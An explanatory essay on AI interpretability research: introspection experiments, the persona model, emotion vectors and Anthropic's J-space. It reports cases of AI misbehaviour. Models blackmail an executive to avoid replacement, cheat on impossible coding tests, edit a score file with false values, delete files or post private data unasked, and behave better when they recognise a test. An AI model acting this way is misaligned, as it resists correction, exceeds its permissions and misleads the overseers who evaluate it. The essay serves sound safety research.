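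The wrong answers suggest why the two rates differ. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a model that had partly recognised "ocean" might be expected to guess "lake".

Lederman and Mahowald argue that these models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They attribute correct naming to the injection itself, which keeps making the word more likely while the model answers. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the concept far less often, though its detection rate held up. Correct names also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones, as if the injection needed time to take effect.

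This is a problem for Lindsey's remark that Claude knows what it is thinking about, but less of one for his paper. He wrote there that the interesting part was how the model notices an injection at all, and that it was unsurprising that it then talked about the concept. Random vectors with no known meaning led Claude to report apparently arbitrary words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". His definition of introspection also covers a model that recognises only that a thought is out of place. Lederman and Mahowald accept this as introspection too, and compare it to a well-known theory that people often sense something in their own minds and then invent an explanation for it. But it does much less for transparency, because a user who asks why Claude gave some advice needs more than a report that something felt odd.

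Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found some evidence that models have access to the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied noticing anything, but the predictions read from its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's choices among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, out of about 3.2 for perfect identification.

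Lederman and Mahowald object that this method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being pushed towards its name. The effect of the prompt is also puzzling, because *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports similar shifts from vague or mechanistically wrong explanations, including poetic ones about resonance and echoes. The model evidently didn't need correct facts about itself to do better. The hidden signals do suggest that simply counting yes and no answers can miss detections, and Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in both of their models.

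### Other explanations for the effect

Lindsey's yes-or-no control has a weakness. Claude can be sure that Australia is smaller than Asia, but it has little basis for certainty about injected thoughts. A small push towards "yes" might therefore change only its answer about injected thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the original. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still detected real injections more often than that at those settings, so a bias towards answering yes explains part of the effect in Qwen but apparently not all of it.

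Other tests reached more negative conclusions. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on open-weight models, examined whether injection also shifts the probability of "yes" on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for separating introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result when the model had to both detect and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald had found some cases where the same model did both, so the result seems to depend heavily on the settings.

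A more basic objection is that the model may be responding to anything unusual, whether in its activations or in the input text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input text. They infer that success on such tests reflects general anomaly detection. Lindsey's second experiment doesn't answer this objection, because he asked Claude for either a word or the sentence, and never asked whether something unusual came from its activations or from the text.

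*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* also questions why a model would learn to introspect. It points out that models learn mainly by predicting text from other writers, for which knowledge of their own activations seems of little use. The essay accepts that noticing odd combinations of concepts could be useful, but argues that representing them as one's own thoughts takes several more steps. One reader replied with a test that avoids yes-or-no answers by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. The reader reported that larger models did better.

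Lindsey has helped to answer some of these objections. He and Ameisen advised Macar, Yang and colleagues on *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that tested open-weight models. The models still detected injected thoughts when the prompt changed, without false positives, and the team could not reduce this ability to a single simple bias. They also report that it is absent before post-training and strongest when the model speaks as its Assistant character. This fits the essay's doubts that a model could learn introspection from other people's text, but it also suggests that post-training can produce the ability without anyone aiming for it. The study doesn't show that a model can tell an injected thought from an odd input.

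Derek Shiller, whom Lindsey had thanked for inspiring one of the paper's added controls, published the broadest review, *LLM Introspection*, on 4 December 2026. He reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He also examined how often models deny having mental states because they identify as AI, which can hide a detection. Shiller (2026) calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection.

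Shiller's verdict depends partly on his assumption that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, so an ordinary explanation that covers most of the effect counts heavily against introspection. Someone who finds introspection more plausible could give more weight to the part of the effect left unexplained. Shiller doesn't claim to have settled the matter for Claude, since outsiders can't inject concepts into the models that seem the best candidates. He argues that researchers who can do so now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could start by repeating the 2025 test on Claude with the injection switched off before it answers, and checking whether it can still name the concept.

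## The 2026 interviews on Claude's character, emotions and unspoken thoughts

In 2025 Lindsey told Axios that people who talk to a language model are talking to a character it plays. He explained the idea in full on 7 April 2026, in the podcast he recorded with his father.

### The author and the character

Lindsey described a conversation with Claude as a play that the user and the language model write together. The model receives an unfinished script of a dialogue between a human and an AI assistant. Whatever the user types becomes the human's lines, and the model continues the script by predicting what the assistant would say. Even a model that has only learned to predict text can hold a passable conversation this way. If the human in the script asks who was president in 1950, an assistant would probably give the right answer, so the model predicts that answer.

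Post-training then teaches the model what this assistant is like, for example that Claude is good at maths, is friendly without being annoying, and would never help anyone make a bioweapon. Anthropic describes the character in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and Lindsey said the aim is for all post-training data to reinforce it. The model can still write other characters. If the script named Joan of Arc in place of the assistant, the model would write her lines, though probably less well. Anthropic doesn't let users change the script in this way. They can only ask Claude to play Joan, and the model then writes a story in which Claude tells a story about her.

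Six weeks earlier, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had named this account in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting the idea to earlier writers. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the language model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant character, much as readers discuss what someone in a novel wants. The distinction also fits Claude's false claim to have carried the 1, since a human character would say the same.

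Some of their evidence comes from things Claude says that nobody trained it to say. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it finished the sentence with making paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories.

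Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the author's limited ability, since a writer who is bad at arithmetic can't write a character who is good at it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and most other behaviour can be explained as poor writing.

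### Blackmail and drift

Lindsey used the analogy to explain a well-known Anthropic test. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that the company is about to replace it and that the man in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Some older models threatened to reveal the affair unless he delayed the shutdown.

Lindsey called this a "Chekhov's gun effect", after the principle that a gun shown early in a play has to go off later. Anyone who read those emails in a novel would expect the AI to blackmail the man. The model tends both to keep Claude in character and to write a good story. Sometimes the second tendency is stronger, as when a bad writer makes characters act unlike themselves to suit the plot.

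A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the test's designers wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers, according to a passage that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced.

Lindsey presented the Chekhov explanation as his own mental model, not as a finding. The explanation also raises a difficulty for Anthropic's approach. If the plot can override the character, something outside the character partly determines Claude's behaviour, and giving Claude a good character won't be enough to make it safe. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the character has such influence. They describe one view in which the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims, and another in which it is a neutral engine that only simulates. The author in Lindsey's explanation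 falls between the two, because it has no secret plan but does prefer a good plot.

He explained drift in long conversations in a similar way. After a long, casual exchange about someone's feelings, the text begins to look like an internet forum, and the model starts to write Claude as the sort of person who would post there. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who measured such drift along a direction in models' activations that they call the "Assistant Axis". Helpful professional characters lie near the Assistant's end of this axis. Emotional conversations moved the models away from that end, and the models then behaved less like assistants. These measurements confirm that models drift, but they don't show that the models are imitating people on a forum.

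### How narrow training can produce a bad character

The analogy works best for emergent misalignment, a 2025 result. Researchers gave an ordinary model a little extra training on one specific fault, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong answers to maths problems. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Lindsey gave the example of a user who asks how to deal with a difficult sister and gets the answer "Strangle her."

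According to Lindsey, the model infers the rule behind its training examples. In effect, it infers what kind of person would give wrong answers while obviously knowing the right ones, and one possibility is a psychopath. Marks and colleagues describe the same step as updating probabilities. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and insecure code that nobody asked for makes a malicious Assistant more likely.

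Researchers have tested a prediction of this explanation. If the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, so the same training should do much less harm. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

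Lindsey also said that the model contains a set of neurons that "are the evil persona". The nearest evidence Marks and colleagues cite is from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The feature was more active after the harmful training and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering it increased or reduced the bad behaviour. Other work separates "evil" into smaller features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, so a single evil persona is a simplification.

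### Desperation and cheating

A model that predicts what people write needs to keep track of their emotions, because an angry customer writes differently from a happy one. Lindsey argued that the model uses the same machinery to decide what Claude does. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), published five days before the podcast, presents the evidence for this. Lindsey was one of its main contributors.

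They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations on the text. To get a vector for each emotion, they subtracted the average across all the emotions from the activations for that emotion, much as Lindsey had done for concepts such as "bread". They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words, they gave Claude versions of a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. The activity of the vectors changed with the dose.

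Lindsey told his father that when Claude repeatedly fails at a coding task, its "desperation neurons" become more active with each failure and push it to cheat. In the published example, Claude had to add up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so Claude could pass by using a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose as Claude's honest attempts failed and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

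The researchers then steered Claude on this task and in a version of the blackmail scenario, using the vectors at 5% of the typical size of its activations.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly weakened "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. So Lindsey's statement that Claude stops cheating when researchers turn desperation off is accurate for the list task but slightly too strong in general. The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so well that it never blackmailed anyone.

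Lindsey added that the emotion often doesn't show in what Claude writes, and the experiments support him. When "desperate" was strengthened, Claude cheated on the list task but wrote calmly. Weakening "calm" left more traces of emotion in its writing, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

### When positive emotions do harm

Lindsey also described a result from the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on the day of the recording. Earlier versions of that model sometimes deleted files or posted private information publicly without being asked. Positive emotions increased shortly before these actions. When researchers steered against those emotions, the model was more likely to stop and consider whether the action was a good idea. Lindsey gave no figures, so this evidence is weaker than his evidence for the claim about desperation.

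It does fit what Sofroniew and colleagues found when users expressed false beliefs. One user thought their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally suggested ways to test this, but when the "loving" vector was strengthened, it advised the user not to fear their "gift". Strengthening "happy" or "calm" also made Claude more inclined to agree with users, and weakening any of the three made it harsher. The calm that prevented blackmail would therefore make Claude worse at correcting people.

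### Whether "desperation" is the right word

Neuroscientists have responded to the emotion research with interest and some reservations. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* puts the word "emotions" in quotation marks. Stanford's Luo Lab accepts that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but considers it debatable whether the models' emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

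The word "desperate" is useful because it helps people predict behaviour. Someone who knew only its ordinary meaning would guess that strengthening the vector leads to cheating and blackmail, which a neutral label such as "pattern 52" would not have helped them do. Such guesses are not always right, however. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

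The word "desperation" is misleading if it suggests that Claude is in a desperate state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters as well as Claude's, which have no special status. The vectors also follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Lindsey describes desperation building up over several failures, but the model may be activating the concept afresh at each step after looking back at the earlier text. The researchers call these effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any subjective experience.

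### The case against training by guilt

Brink Lindsey asked whether Anthropic could deter bad behaviour by making Claude feel bad about it. His son Jack said the company already monitors activations during training, and representations of guilt or shame help it find problems because they become active when the model does something it represents as bad. He opposed strengthening these reactions, because constantly shaming a person may stop bad behaviour but also has strange side effects, and a model that imitates human psychology might develop similar ones. He would rather teach Claude to handle difficult situations as a wise and compassionate person would.

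This argument depends on how far the comparison with people holds, and he offered no experiment in which guilt had done such damage. Sofroniew and colleagues rely less on that comparison when they argue that penalising displays of negative emotion may teach a model to hide the display while keeping the underlying representation, and that this concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. That would matter because they found that the "desperate" representation could already influence Claude to cheat without any sign of desperation in the text.

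### J-space and how Anthropic found it

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading some of what Claude leaves out of its text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper by Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues. People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so the researchers looked for activation patterns that are similarly available for Claude to put into words.

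Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. J-space is the collection of these patterns. Only a few dozen concepts are active in it at once, and it makes up under 10% of Claude's internal activity.

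The team tested whether Claude can report its unspoken thoughts. They asked it to think of a sport without naming it, and "soccer" was at the top of the J-lens list. When they replaced the soccer pattern with one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. When they injected the pattern for "lightning" and asked Claude about injected thoughts, it named lightning.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers had selected each pattern for making Claude more likely to say a particular word. That definition nearly guarantees that Claude will say "rugby" after the swap. Lederman and Mahowald had raised much the same problem with concept injection.

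In other swaps, the answer is a different word from the one inserted, which avoids this problem. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, Claude first has to think of a spider. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A single swap, from "France" to "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. This is good evidence that several processes use the same representation.

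Claude also has some control over J-space. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in J-space, followed by "seven" at later layers. As in Lindsey's aquarium experiment, telling Claude not to think about something still partly activated the concept. This time, words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside it.

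Most of what Claude does doesn't depend on the J-space. When the team removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

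### What Lindsey wants to use it for

Lindsey told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that this work has scientific value and helps people judge whether an AI is acting maliciously, according to TechNews' *AI 會「反省」嗎？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the interview.

One application is detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In the April podcast, Lindsey said that researchers can see representations meaning roughly "this looks like a test", and that one earlier model behaved worse when they turned these off. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under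 1% of real conversations.

The J-space team repeated the blackmail scenario with the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-space before Claude had written anything, and Claude never blackmailed anyone. When the team turned off the patterns for such words, Claude sometimes did.

This fits poorly with the Chekhov explanation. If Claude blackmails people because the emails read like fiction, removing its sense that they are fictional should make blackmail less likely. Perhaps following a plot and recognising a test are separate processes, and newer models recognise tests more often. The Chekhov explanation may hold for the older models Lindsey had in mind, but this experiment doesn't support it.

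Anthropic also used the J-lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. "Realistic" appeared in J-space as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended the fake data to look plausible. One word is weak evidence of that intention, because it could also reflect just a judgement about the numbers.

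Anthropic has begun to influence J-space as well as read it. Researchers trained a model on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but not on the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in J-space while it worked. But such training might also teach a model to have reassuring words in J-space, which would make the J-lens less useful as a check.

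### "Thoughts" and consciousness

Anthropic often calls what these tools read "thoughts". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Commenting on the 2025 introspection paper, Kush Varshney of IBM did not object to borrowing terms from human cognition, as long as people resist believing that what the model does is the same as human cognition. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, responds "Again?" to the news that Anthropic can monitor Claude's thoughts, and points to the hidden reasoning that circuit tracing had already found.

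"Thought" seems a fair word for the spider example, since the concept appears nowhere in the text and changing the concept changes the answer. But the word describes activations in general poorly. Anthropic says over nine-tenths of the activity lies outside J-space and runs automatically, so the J-space paper gives a reason to use the word more sparingly than the company does.

The dispute over consciousness is harder to settle, because the paper draws on global workspace theory, which is a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that makes it available to all of them. J-space resembles such a channel, and in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to its patterns as to ordinary ones.

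Anthropic's answer, like Lindsey's introspection paper, distinguishes access consciousness from having experiences. Anthropic says the results are relevant to access consciousness but do not show that Claude has experiences, and it doubts that any experiment could prove whether Claude does.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, tie consciousness more closely to the workspace. They helped develop the theory and discussed the findings with Lindsey over several rounds before publication, which led Anthropic to add to its report. In their version of the theory, being conscious of something is information entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine could in principle be conscious. On this view, whether Claude is conscious depends on whether it has a full workspace.

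Dehaene and Naccache do, however, require two abilities of a conscious machine. It must be able to select information and make it available for flexible use, and the France and China swap supports the claim that Claude can do this. It must also be able to gather information about itself and use that in its reasoning. The evidence for this second ability includes the disputed introspection experiments, so even on their theory the J-space results alone don't settle whether Claude is conscious.

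Claude's workspace also differs from the brain's in structure. Signals in the brain's workspace keep circulating through the same circuits, whereas Claude's workspace develops over a single pass through its layers. Claude can make up for this by writing out its reasoning and looking back at earlier text. Anthropic suggests that circulating signals may therefore not be strictly necessary for the functions of conscious access. Someone who thinks consciousness itself depends on circulating signals could accept this and still deny that Claude is conscious.
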